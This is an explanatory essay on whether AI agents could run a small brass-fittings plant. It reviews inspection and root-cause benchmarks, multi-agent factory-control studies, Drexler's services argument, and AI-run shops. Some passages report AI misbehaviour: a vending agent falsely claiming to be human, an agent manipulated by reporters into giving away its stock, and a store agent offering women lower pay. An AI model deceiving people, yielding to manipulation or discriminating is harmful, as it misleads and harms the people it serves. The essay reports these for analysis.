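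Deciding whether to pass or reject the part then takes only a subtraction, which needs no AI. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) explains that reading an instrument is difficult because it combines precise vision with small calculations, such as working out the value of one tick mark. A gauge with a data cable sends the number directly, so a model doesn't have to read the dial.

Preparing the inspection takes more skill. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that manual gauges are flexible but slow, while coordinate-measuring machines usually need a tested program for each part. In the paper's system, FRAME, a small Qwen model reads the inspection request, works out which features it covers and proposes the next action. One robot arm turns the part over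 and another scans it with a laser. Fixed code then compares the results with the tolerances, and the model can't approve a part. If a measurement is missing or poor, FRAME repeats it or sends the part to a person.

In physical tests, FRAME accepted fewer bad parts than a system that let a vision-language model control the inspection freely. Most of the test parts were 3D-printed. FRAME received the specification in a structured form, so the tests don't show that the model could extract it from an ordinary drawing.

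### Noticing a change before it causes scrap

Measurements can also reveal a problem while every part is still good. A control chart, a method that *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) traces to Shewhart's work of 1931, plots the average of each small group of measurements between two limits. Suppose the fitting's diameter normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, and the operator takes the day's 20 measurements in five groups of four. The limits for a group's average are

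16.00 ± 3 × 0.01 ÷ √4

or 15.985 and 16.015 mm. An average of 16.02 mm is a warning, even though all four fittings may be well within the tolerance of 15.95 to 16.05 mm.

If nothing has changed, a group's average has about a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits, according to *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025). With 100 groups a month, the plant would get a false alarm about once every four months, assuming the groups are independent. They weren't in the factory the paper studied, and standard charts would have stopped production far too often. Tool wear causes a similar problem on a lathe, so the engineer would have to plot the deviation from the expected wear instead. A spreadsheet can draw either chart, so a model would be useful mainly for choosing the right one.

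### When only 1% of parts are bad

Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 fittings are bad. An inspector who catches 95% of bad parts and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones will reject 95 bad fittings and 495 good ones. Of the 590 rejects, only 16% are bad, and five bad fittings still reach customers.

The plant can have a person check all 590 instead of scrapping them. At 30 seconds each, that takes about five hours a month, which is manageable. If the inspector rejected half of all good parts, the same check would take 42 hours. The false rejection rate therefore matters a great deal, and ordinary accuracy scores can hide it.

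Many tests of defect detection contain a far higher share of bad parts than a production line does. In MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of industrial products, 93 of the 115 test images of metal nuts show a defect, according to *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026). A program that rejected every nut would therefore be right on 81% of these images.

### General-purpose models and trained detectors

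A typical defect detector learns from photographs of good parts only. PatchCore, for example, divides these photographs into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and stores the lists. It then compares each patch of a new photograph with the most similar one in storage. A large difference suggests a defect, and the plant decides how large a difference is enough to reject a part. This works well for scratches and cracks, but an undamaged screw in the wrong place may match a stored patch and pass.

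*MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models and trained detectors on the same images. On the MVTec AD images, GPT-5 caught 95.9% of the defective parts and HGAD, a trained detector, caught 96.1%. But the published scores imply that GPT-5 also rejected about two thirds of the good parts, while HGAD rejected 4% to 5%. At the fittings plant, each would catch about 96 of the 100 bad fittings, but GPT-5 would also reject about 6,600 good ones and HGAD fewer than 500.

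The comparison somewhat favours the detectors. HGAD had trained on good examples of the same products, while GPT-5 saw one good example alongside each photograph. Yao and colleagues also chose the cut-offs that gave the detectors their best results. Still, a plant that makes one product can easily supply good examples, so the training advantage would exist in practice too.

GPT-5 is also over a year old. *AnomalyClaw* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.5 against detectors that had only four defect-free examples of each product. It measured AUROC, the probability that a system gives a random defective part a higher defect score than a random good one. Guessing gets 0.5. The table covers three of the paper's datasets, with 120 test images each.

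| System | MVTec AD | VisA (more complex products) | MVTec LOCO (includes missing or misplaced parts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 with inspection tools | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.770 |
| SubspaceAD, a detector | 0.966 | 0.919 | 0.701 |
| AnomalyDINO, a detector | 0.975 | 0.889 | 0.642 |

With so few examples, the detectors have only a small lead on ordinary defects, and GPT-5.5 with tools does better on the dataset that includes assembly errors. But AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a model can rank parts well and still reject far too many. A plant could correct this by running the model on a few hundred known-good fittings and adjusting the cut-off.

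People are still much better than AI models at deciding whether a part is good. AnomalyClaw reports human scores on MMAD, a set of 39,672 multiple-choice questions about industrial images. On the good-or-bad questions, experts got 95.2%, ordinary people 86.9%, GPT-5.5 70.0%, and GPT-5.5 with tools 72.5%. Averaged over all seven types of question, GPT-5.5 with tools slightly beat ordinary people, 79.2% to 78.7%, but that average includes easier tasks such as naming the object. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticizes MMAD's format because a real inspector doesn't get a list of possible answers.

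According to *AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the results are poor because general-purpose models usually process each image separately and compare the two only in language, so they easily miss a difference that is hard to put into words. Yao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on other inspection datasets, which raised its accuracy on MVTec AD from 75.0% to 88.8%. Giving it a list of the defects to expect raised this to 91.0%. But *InspectorGPT* (2026) notes that some models became worse at telling good parts from bad after such training.

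### Seeing a part and knowing what it is

Inspectors also have to spot a part that has no defects but is the wrong one, such as a fitting with a 12 mm thread in a box of 14 mm fittings. *FORGE* (Jian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on this and two related tasks, using about 12,000 samples made from photographs and 3D scans of real parts. The models had to find the part that didn't belong in a batch, find the part that broke the rules of an assembly, and classify a surface as good, cracked, cut, dented or deformed. The table gives the best score by any model, with photographs as input for batches and assemblies and three views of a 3D scan for surfaces.

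| Task | No examples | Two solved examples | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong part in a batch | 76.2% | 85.2% | 25.0% |
| Wrong part in an assembly | 58.1% | 71.5% | 29.5% |
| Type of surface damage | 28.3% | 47.1% | 20.0% |

Models did better when the wrong part was a different kind of part than when it was the right kind in the wrong size or version. At the fittings plant, a wrong size or version is much more likely.

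Jian and colleagues then tested whether the models failed to see the parts or didn't know enough about them. They labelled the parts in a photograph with letters and asked five models to give the position of each letter. Four of the five were right at least 97.6% of the time. In another experiment, the models received a full parts list and had to name the missing part. Gemini 3 Flash got 90.7% of the photographs right overall but only 36.7% of those with a missing flat washer. The models could tell that a washer was missing, but not whether it was the flat or the spring washer. Jian and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of manufacturing knowledge, not an inability to locate parts.

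That explanation fits the batch and assembly tasks better than the surface task. A model can find a washer in a photograph without seeing the detail that distinguishes it from another washer, and finding a part is even weaker evidence that the model can see a shallow dent. The surface defects were also simulated and added to 3D scans, so the scores may be low partly because the images were unfamiliar.

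Training can easily supply some of the missing knowledge. After training on screws, a model with 3 billion parameters almost doubled its score at finding the wrong nut in a batch, matching a model 78 times its size. Newer general-purpose models may also have more of this knowledge. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly classified every part in a small test that included bearings, gears and pulleys. But Astra chose from a list of part types, and the test didn't involve defects.

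### Whether using a detector counts as inspecting

If a general-purpose model sends photographs to a trained detector and acts on the answers, it is debatable whether the model can inspect parts. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ADClaw*, provide some evidence on how to divide the credit. They gave a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters a set of image-analysis tools and varied how it could use them. Its scores on MMAD's good-or-bad questions were:

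- 65.0% without tools
- 69.8% with the tools in a fixed order
- 72.4% when it chose the tools itself
- 75.0% when it wrote code to combine their results.

In one case, the model suspected a missing screw. Its code found that all the parts were present but a washer had the wrong shape, so the model changed its diagnosis to a broken washer.

About half of the ten-point gain came from having the tools, and the other half from using them more flexibly. Some of the second half is due to the harness, which also stored the measurements and checked them against each other. People had organized and reviewed the rules describing a normal product.

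One view is that a model has the skill of inspection even when it relies on a separate defect detector, just as we credit a human inspector who uses a micrometer and a coordinate-measuring machine. Coverage allows suitable tools, so on this view current models cover visual inspection wherever a good detector is available. The opposite view is that the skill belongs to the detector. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, PatchCore scored an AUROC of 0.985 on MVTec AD without any language model, so an agent that only passed on its results would add nothing. On this view, general-purpose models cover some checks of assemblies, but not the search for small surface defects.

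The permissive answer fits the definition of coverage but leaves out the work of setting up and monitoring the detector. Someone has to choose the camera and lighting, photograph a few hundred good fittings, set the cut-off and notice when the detector stops working properly. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) found that changing the background of the images lowered the performance of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. An agent that can direct all this work does most of a quality engineer's job, regardless of which software examines the images. If an engineer does it instead, the agent only reads the output of an ordinary inspection system.

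Researchers are making defect classifiers easier to set up. *Beyond CLIP* (2026) studies classifiers that need a written description of the defect and as few as two reference images of each kind, and aims to reduce the manual work of writing the descriptions. A general-purpose model is well suited to writing these descriptions.

Speed is another reason to leave routine inspection to a detector. In its most reliable version, ADClaw took an average of 27 seconds per image, and 6% of its attempts ended without a report. At the plant's pace of one fitting every 57.6 seconds, it could check two photographs of each, which may not show every side. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) tested a trained network on surface defects, and the network took 0.06 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. The plant could run a fast detector on every fitting and the general-purpose model only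 on the rejects.

### Finding the cause

The plant has to notice that defects have risen before anyone can look for a cause. If 1% of the day's 500 fittings are bad, an accurate inspector rejects about five, and a control chart for rejects would signal a problem at 12. An inspector who also rejects 5% of the good fittings rejects about 30 a day, and the chart's limit rises to 45. If the number of bad fittings then triples to 15 a day, total rejects reach only about 39, and the chart will probably not signal a problem. The plant should therefore chart only the rejects that a second check has confirmed.

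Manufacturers usually investigate defects in a set order. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes how staff in drug manufacturing contain the problem, then look for its cause, for example by repeatedly asking why. They correct the cause and check that the correction worked. If cheaper brass was wearing out the tools at the fittings plant, the evidence would be spread across records of inspections, tool changes and purchases. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual plan for automating this work, in which a vision model finds the defect and an agent searches the records for an explanation.

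The best test of such an agent is *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It evaluated 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 quality-engineering tasks in 15 industrial cases. Eight of the cases follow real improvement projects, though the data are artificial. The agent must check that each step of the analysis is valid before starting the next, and sometimes the right decision is to stop or take another route.

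An agent might have to check the gauge first. Suppose the true diameters of the fittings have a standard deviation of 0.010 mm, and repeated measurements of the same fitting have a standard deviation of 0.004 mm. The total spread is √(0.010² + 0.004²), or about 0.0108 mm, and the gauge's share is 0.004 ÷ 0.0108, or 37%. The benchmark's rule, which comes from the car industry, allows at most 30%. The agent should have the gauge repaired or replaced before it concludes that the lathe or the brass is at fault.

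The models made the right decision 92% of the time when a check passed and they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when a check failed. Often they had done the check correctly. In 174 cases, an agent recorded the correct result and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out. For example, the models regularly calculated whether a process could hold its tolerance after a control chart had shown that the process was unstable. The fittings lathe would score well on that calculation, with a tolerance band of 0.10 mm and a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, but the score means little if the average is drifting.

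The 19% figure is harsh because a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent ignores the result. Quality experts who reviewed a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course. That is still far too often for a plant that might replace a lathe because of the analysis. Peng and colleagues didn't have people attempt the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

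The instructions made a large difference for some models. When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task, its success rate after failed checks rose from 23% to 79%. But when it should have continued, it stopped or went wrong more often, and its success rate fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% after failed checks without getting worse when it should have continued. A harness could enforce some of the rules, for instance by withholding production data until the gauge has passed, but that doesn't work when the check and the invalid analysis use the same data.

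There is less evidence from real failures. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports 120 agent runs on two real test failures at a maker of network equipment. A single agent produced reports faster and more cheaply than a group of agents, but two cases are too few to show how often it would find the cause. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a benchmark of software failures in which even strong models found well under half of the causes, and a successor in which many of the correct answers lacked supporting evidence.

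Records alone may not show what caused the defects. If the plant changed its brass and its cutting fluid in the same week, both changes will coincide with the rise in defects. The agent could ask the operators to run the old brass on one lathe and the new brass on the other for a day, with the same fluid in both. Each lathe makes 250 fittings a day, so a defect rate of 1% would produce two or three bad fittings and a rate of 3% would produce seven or eight, a difference too small to be conclusive. The agent would learn more by having the operators measure how quickly the diameter grows on each lathe, since that shows tool wear directly.

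## One agent or many: coordinating the plant

Suppose an agent has worked out that the cheaper brass is wearing out the tools. Someone still has to order different brass, have the operators change tools more often until it arrives, and schedule the extra stoppages. One agent could do all of this, or several could divide the work. Either way, the decisions have to be consistent with each other, and tests of separate skills don't measure that.

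### What coordination adds

Decisions fit together only if they are based on the same facts about the plant, called its shared state. Suppose the buying agent's records show 130 bars of brass, but the operators have used 30 of them without recording it. The agent places an order two days later, when the recorded stock falls below the reorder point of 111. By then the rack holds 80 bars, enough for eight days, but a delivery takes ten. Both lathes stop for two days, even though the agent applied the formula correctly.

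Agents' goals can also conflict. A maintenance agent may schedule a lathe to stop for an hour so a worn bearing can be replaced, while a delivery agent schedules it to keep running. Each plan may be right for that agent's own job, so someone has to weigh the risk of a breakdown against the risk of a late order.

When work passes from one station to the next, information has to go with it. If an operator changes a tool halfway through a tray of 50 fittings, the inspector should measure some from each half. An inspector who doesn't know about the change may measure three from the first half and pass the whole tray.

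A breakdown forces the plant to change several plans at once. With one lathe out of action, the other makes 288 fittings a day, 212 too few. After a two-day repair, the plant is 424 fittings behind and has only 76 a day of spare capacity, so it needs almost six working days to catch up. An agent could arrange overtime or deliver part of an order late, but it would then also have to change the operators' hours or the delivery date promised to the customer.

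### An early laboratory plant

*Towards autonomous system* (Xia, Shenoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at the University of Stuttgart began connecting language models to a small physical plant. In a later version, described in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2024), a manager agent divides a request into subtasks, and operator agents each control one piece of equipment. The agents share an event log, but each receives only the entries that concern its job. Software also translates the signals for each agent. For example, the same change from 0 to 1 in a PLC can mean "motor on" for the equipment and "logistics task starts" for the production plan.

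The researchers tested GPT-4o on 100 decisions from this plant. It gave the right command in all 68 routine cases, where written procedures covered the situation, but in only 41% of the 32 unexpected ones. After training on the same 100 cases, it got every one right. That shows a model can learn a plant's routines, but not that it can handle new surprises. Each case also required only one command, so the test didn't show whether the agents could recover from a fault that takes many steps to find and work around.

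### One line, three designs

In October 2026, a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich tested this in a simulation of a small demonstration factory that fits wooden blocks onto plates (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*). Plates travel around a six-sided conveyor with one station on each side. One supplies empty plates, two fit the blocks, one inspects the product, one removes the blocks from faulty products, and one sends finished products out. The agents control the line with commands such as "move plate" and "insert", and a simple order needs at least 18 commands.

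The researchers ran the line with Gemma4:31B, a model small enough for a single workstation, and tried three ways of organizing control. In the single-agent design, one agent controlled all six stations and the conveyor. In the peer design, each station had its own agent, which could move plates along its side of the conveyor and message certain other agents. In the orchestrator design, a central agent ran the conveyor and delegated the remaining work to six station agents.

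Each design attempted nine challenges, ten times each. The last three involved faults that no command reported. Two were silent faults, in which a machine reports success even though nothing happened. The table shows how often each design completed the order.

| Challenge | Single agent | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: Single orders, including one refill and one faulty block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
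| 6: Two orders at once | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 7: One station has only defective blocks | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| 8: One station reports inserting blocks but doesn't | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 9: One stretch of conveyor reports moving plates but doesn't | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean | 93% | 93% | 87% |

The averages look similar because all three designs completed every run of the first five challenges. On the three challenges with hidden faults, the single agent and the peers averaged 80%, while the orchestrator averaged 63%.

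### Defective blocks and a stuck conveyor

In challenge 7, the product keeps failing inspection because every block in the first assembly station is bad. The second station has good blocks of the same types, but the agents aren't told to use it. They have to notice the pattern in the failures and send the plate to the second station.

The single agent did this in all ten runs. In one, it wrote that the first station might be producing defective blocks and proposed trying the other. The orchestrator usually kept sending the plate back and forth between the first assembly station and inspection until time ran out. Its runs averaged about two million tokens, compared with 463,000 for the single agent.

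The orchestrator may have done badly, despite its view of the whole line, because it received separate reports from its station agents. The single agent inserted the blocks itself, saw the inspection results and had the commands for the other station, all in one working memory. In the orchestrator's case, the assembly agent could truthfully report that it had inserted five blocks, and the inspection agent that the product had failed, without either suggesting a different station. The orchestrator's instructions may also have contributed, because they specified which station should handle which type of block. If it followed them too closely, the 20% partly reflects how people wrote the instructions, and adding a line about what to do after two failures might raise it considerably.

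In challenge 9, the agent orders a plate to move clockwise and the conveyor reports success, but the plate doesn't move. The solution is to send it counterclockwise. The orchestrator found this solution in every run, probably because it had little to do apart from moving plates and delegating, so it had few other explanations to consider when a plate failed to arrive.

The single agent also controlled the conveyor, but it had to keep track of assembly, inspection and delivery too. Köhle and colleagues found that it got caught in long series of retries, and it used over a million tokens on average in this challenge. Among the peers, no agent was in charge of planning for the whole line. Each could control only its own side of the conveyor, so a new route required several agents to learn about the fault and cooperate.

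Ten runs are too few to distinguish 40% from 50%, but the gaps between 20% and 100% are too large to be due to chance. In both challenges, the successful design let one agent both see evidence of the fault and work around it. When blocks were defective, that meant combining assembly with inspection, and when the conveyor was stuck, it meant keeping transport separate from almost everything else. A real plant will have both kinds of fault and can't reorganize its agents for each one.

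*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats central and decentralized control as two ends of a range. Köhle and colleagues suggest a design in between, giving the peers a shared memory or a channel that reaches all of them. The choice of design might also matter less with a stronger model. Gemma4:31B is far smaller than the leading models, so its failures don't show what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do on the same line.

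### The help the agents received

Before every decision, the harness gave the agents a summary of where each plate was, what was on the conveyor, which blocks remained and what inspection had found. When Köhle and colleagues removed this summary from the single-agent design, its mean solve rate fell from 93% to 88%. The agent then had to reconstruct the state of the line from its own past commands, which is hard when some of those commands only appeared to work. Its success rate fell from 40% to 20% on the stuck conveyor and from 100% to 90% on each of the other two hidden faults. The researchers didn't remove the summary from the other designs, because an agent that sees only part of the line can't reconstruct the rest.

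In the simulation, the summary is always right, so when the conveyor falsely reports a move, the summary still shows the plate in its old place and the contradiction reveals the fault. The fittings plant would need a sensor or a person to establish where the tray was. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, lists dependence on precise digital models as a limitation of the Stuttgart work too.

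The harness also hid any command that was physically impossible at that moment. For example, an agent couldn't choose to inspect a product until the plate was inside the inspection station. All three designs had this filter, and the study includes no results without it, so the filter may partly explain the 100% scores on ordinary orders. At the fittings plant, the interlock between the clamp and the spindle does a similar job, and it is only as reliable as the clamp's sensor.

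Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since even the worst loops would have cost about 26 cents each at the prices for renting this model online. Speed is a bigger problem. The three designs averaged between 71 and 196 seconds on the simplest order, while the fittings plant has to finish a piece every 57.6 seconds. Köhle and colleagues propose that agents instead work out the sequence in simulation and turn it into a fixed program, which an engineer approves before it runs on the real line. The PLC would then handle every normal fitting, and an agent would be needed only when something went wrong.

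### When a team does better

Outside factories, too, the best number of agents depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis, web research and planning in a game. They gave every arrangement the same tools and computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by doing more work.

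The best team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent in financial analysis, where agents can look into separate parts of a question at the same time. In the planning game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. A single agent keeps the whole history of the task, while team members have to compress what they know into messages, which leaves things out and uses up part of the budget. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

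These patterns are rough, because the researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in the results. The AI models they tested are also over a year old. But *Notes on Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's tests of August 2026, where coordination became much harder once agents had to rely on each other's work. At the fittings plant, several agents could usefully request quotes from different suppliers at the same time. Recovering from a broken lathe would be a poor task to divide, because the overtime, the brass order and what to tell the customers all depend on the new schedule.

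### What counts as a single system

The claim that one general-purpose model could run a factory leaves open how many agents it may use. Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one copy of a model that does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one continuous loop, though it may use tools. By this strict definition, only one of the three designs in the Siemens study was a single-agent system, even though all three ran on the same model.

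A looser definition includes many copies of one model. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program for translating C code, at a cost of $20,000. The program can compile the Linux operating system. Copies should count if the question is whether one model has all the abilities a factory needs, because they have the same abilities and differ only in their instructions, tools and information.

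But copies of a model don't automatically work towards the same goal. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes another of Anthropic's August tests, in which three identical copies of Claude received contradictory tasks on one shared server. A plant owner could create the same conflict by telling one copy to minimize stock and another never to let the lathes run out of brass. The plant then needs an agent or a person with the authority to choose between the two instructions.

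It is more controversial to count a model together with the specialized tools it directs, such as a scheduling program or a trained defect detector. If buying enough software counted, almost any company could claim to have a general system, and in the *MillBill* tests the software achieved nearly all of the accuracy without a language model. As in inspection, the credit should depend on whether the model or an engineer chose, set up and monitored the tools.

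A plant that makes only brass fittings can run well on a fixed set of programs that engineers have connected. If the owner switches to plastic valves, the engineers have to connect a different set. A broadly competent model could do much of that work itself.

### Drexler's collection of services

The best-known case against expecting one all-purpose agent predates current models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become general as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services" and used "comprehensive" to mean in effect what "general" means in "artificial general intelligence", so the collection as a whole could do anything a single general agent could.

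The argument starts from human organizations, which achieve more than any individual by dividing the work. People can learn chemistry, finance and engineering separately because each field depends little on the details of the others. Drexler saw little benefit in merging the specialists' daily tasks, and argued that managing a chemical plant requires only a limited part of their knowledge. A single system that did everything would still need a similar internal division of labour, but outsiders could not see it. Separate services can also check each other. At the fittings plant, an independent inspection system could reject a batch that the agent running the lathes considered good.

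Drexler said that choosing the services and making them work together is also a service, and that some providers would specialize in "aggregating and coordinating other service providers".

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objected that combining services for a new task is itself difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world. Many tasks also don't divide cleanly. Ngo's example was the essay itself, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing each part. And if many services need the same underlying abilities, building one system with all of them may be more efficient. Ngo still expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system.

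Language models have since strengthened this objection. Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but noted in an update four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler accepted that this weakens the argument that one broad system would be needlessly complex, considerably but not decisively. Drexler also wrote that being able to develop and coordinate general services "amounts to general intelligence".

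The two sides agree on more than it first appears. Drexler's main concern was safety, and whether general ability has to come as one powerful agent with its own goals. The answer can be no even if coordinating a factory takes general competence. The sides still disagree about how much a coordinator needs to understand the work it coordinates. Drexler's picture suits payroll and thread measurement well, because the two tasks have almost nothing in common. But a coordinator with no knowledge of metal cutting would have no reason to look for the link between February's cheap brass and March's worn tools. In the Siemens simulation, the orchestrator had working services for assembly and inspection and still failed eight times out of ten, because it didn't draw the right conclusion from their reports.

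A plant that ran on specialized services could still be good evidence that a general-purpose model can run a factory, provided the model coordinated those services. The evidence would be weak if people had decided in advance which service to use in every situation.

### Thousands of agents on one proof

The largest teams of agents so far have worked on mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents worked on it, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that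 lets a computer check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, according to company figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, which suggests that they worked mostly separately. People chose the problem, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the solution to a related one. How much credit the agents deserve for the method is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the approach Buckmaster and a colleague were using, and that OpenAI denies this.

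Anthropic's agents had a task more like building a factory from a known design. They had to write a complete proof in Lean of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a shared plan that divided the proof into smaller theorems and showed which depended on which. The agents kept each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof, and added a plain-language description so that other agents could find and reuse the theorem. They finished in eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic they wrote no mathematics apart from a one-line statement of the goal.

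These projects show that agents based on current models can divide up a very large job and combine the results. But Lean removes most of the difficulties that a plant would have. An agent can use a theorem without reading its proof or trusting the agent that wrote it, because Lean has already checked the proof. A proved theorem also stays proved, while a lathe may lose its accuracy within days. A failed proof attempt uses only computing time, so thousands of agents can try different ideas at once. The plant has two lathes, and a failed experiment on one uses up brass and delays orders.

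Reliable checking also keeps small errors from adding up. Without it, an agent that gets each part right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting all 100 parts of a job right. If a check catches nine in ten errors and the agent redoes those parts correctly, the chance rises to about 90%. Lean catches practically all such errors. Kim and colleagues estimated from their experiments that errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked independently, but only about 4-fold when a central agent checked the work before combining it.

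Lean can't check whether a theorem states what people wanted to prove, but for Fermat's Last Theorem they had to get only one line right. A specification of the fittings plant would run to many pages and still leave things out, such as how long the spindle keeps turning after the PLC switches it off.

The plant could copy part of the method by checking the work at every handover. A scale under the washing tank's tray could show whether 50 fittings had actually arrived when the conveyor reported delivering them. Other facts can't be checked in time, such as whether a lathe's bearing will last when an agent decides to keep the machine running until Friday.

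## Directing people and running a business for months

The fittings plant has no robots, so an agent that runs it has to work through people. It must tell them what to do, notice when something doesn't happen, and keep to its own plans for months. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats this arrangement as the first of three stages in a rapid expansion of industry. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and eventually microscopic machines do much of the building. The first stage can start before the others because it needs better software but not better robots.

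Forethought imagines workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch the work and advise each person in real time. The recordings would also help AI improve the process and coordinate large groups of people on complicated projects. At the plant, the AI might tell an operator through an earpiece that the cutter sounds dull and that the last ten fittings need measuring.

### The claim of a tenfold gain

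Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions would bring average workers closer to the best ones, who are perhaps two to six times as productive. Better planning would bring average firms closer to the top ones, which are about three times as productive. People who lost office jobs to AI would also move into manual work, which could double output. Multiplying these three gains, using the lowest figure for workers, gives a twelvefold increase (2 × 3 × 2).

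These factors are shaky. The evidence for the first is that US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour and that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, which supports a factor of two much better than a factor of six. Top firms may owe part of their lead to better machines and products, which advice can't supply. They probably also employ better workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts part of that advantage twice. The third factor comes from adding workers, which doesn't make each worker more productive.

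The machines also limit how much a factory can gain from directing its people better. The two lathes can make at most 576 fittings in a working day, so perfect operators would make about 15% more than the current 500. To make more than that, the agent would have to machine each fitting faster, buy more lathes or hire people to run them at night.

Forethought also assumes AI so capable that human mental work is no longer useful, and accepts that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace. An easier test for current models is whether they can direct a few people for several months without ruining the business.

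### From vending machines to a shop

The closest real-world trials are small businesses set up by the start-up Andon Labs. Around mid-2025, it put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic found that the agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, let staff talk it into steep discounts, and lost money.

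Andon and Anthropic then updated the system and added two more agents, one to design merchandise and one to act as chief executive. The business became profitable and expanded to New York and London, according to the Observer. Another of Andon's machines went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). None of these machines had employees for the agents to manage.

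Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco on April 1, 2026, was a much harder test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna had a corporate card, a bank account, internet access, email, Slack, a phone line, security cameras, and records of sales and stock.

The agent found contractors on Yelp, commissioned a mural, and arranged rubbish collection and a burglar alarm. It advertised jobs and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It then hired two full-time employees. So a model available in early 2026 could turn an empty room into a working shop, with people doing the physical work.

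But Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it also placed large, unnecessary orders. According to Success, Luna offered women $2 an hour less than the man it hired, a difference that could get an employer sued.

Soon after the opening, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, nearly all of which would go to rent. Actual revenue was lower. After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000, or $4,000 a month, and just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs also had to pay Anthropic about as much as the shop had taken in, $20,000, for the models.

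The real loss is probably larger than the fall in the balance. The budget and revenue totaled $120,000, so the shop spent about $60,000 from its account. Five months' rent would be $37,500 of that, leaving $22,500 for stock, furnishings and wages for two full-time workers. That seems too little for San Francisco, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of the costs separately.

### The forgotten attendance policy

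In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) explains that Andon's staff eventually told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, and people at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out.

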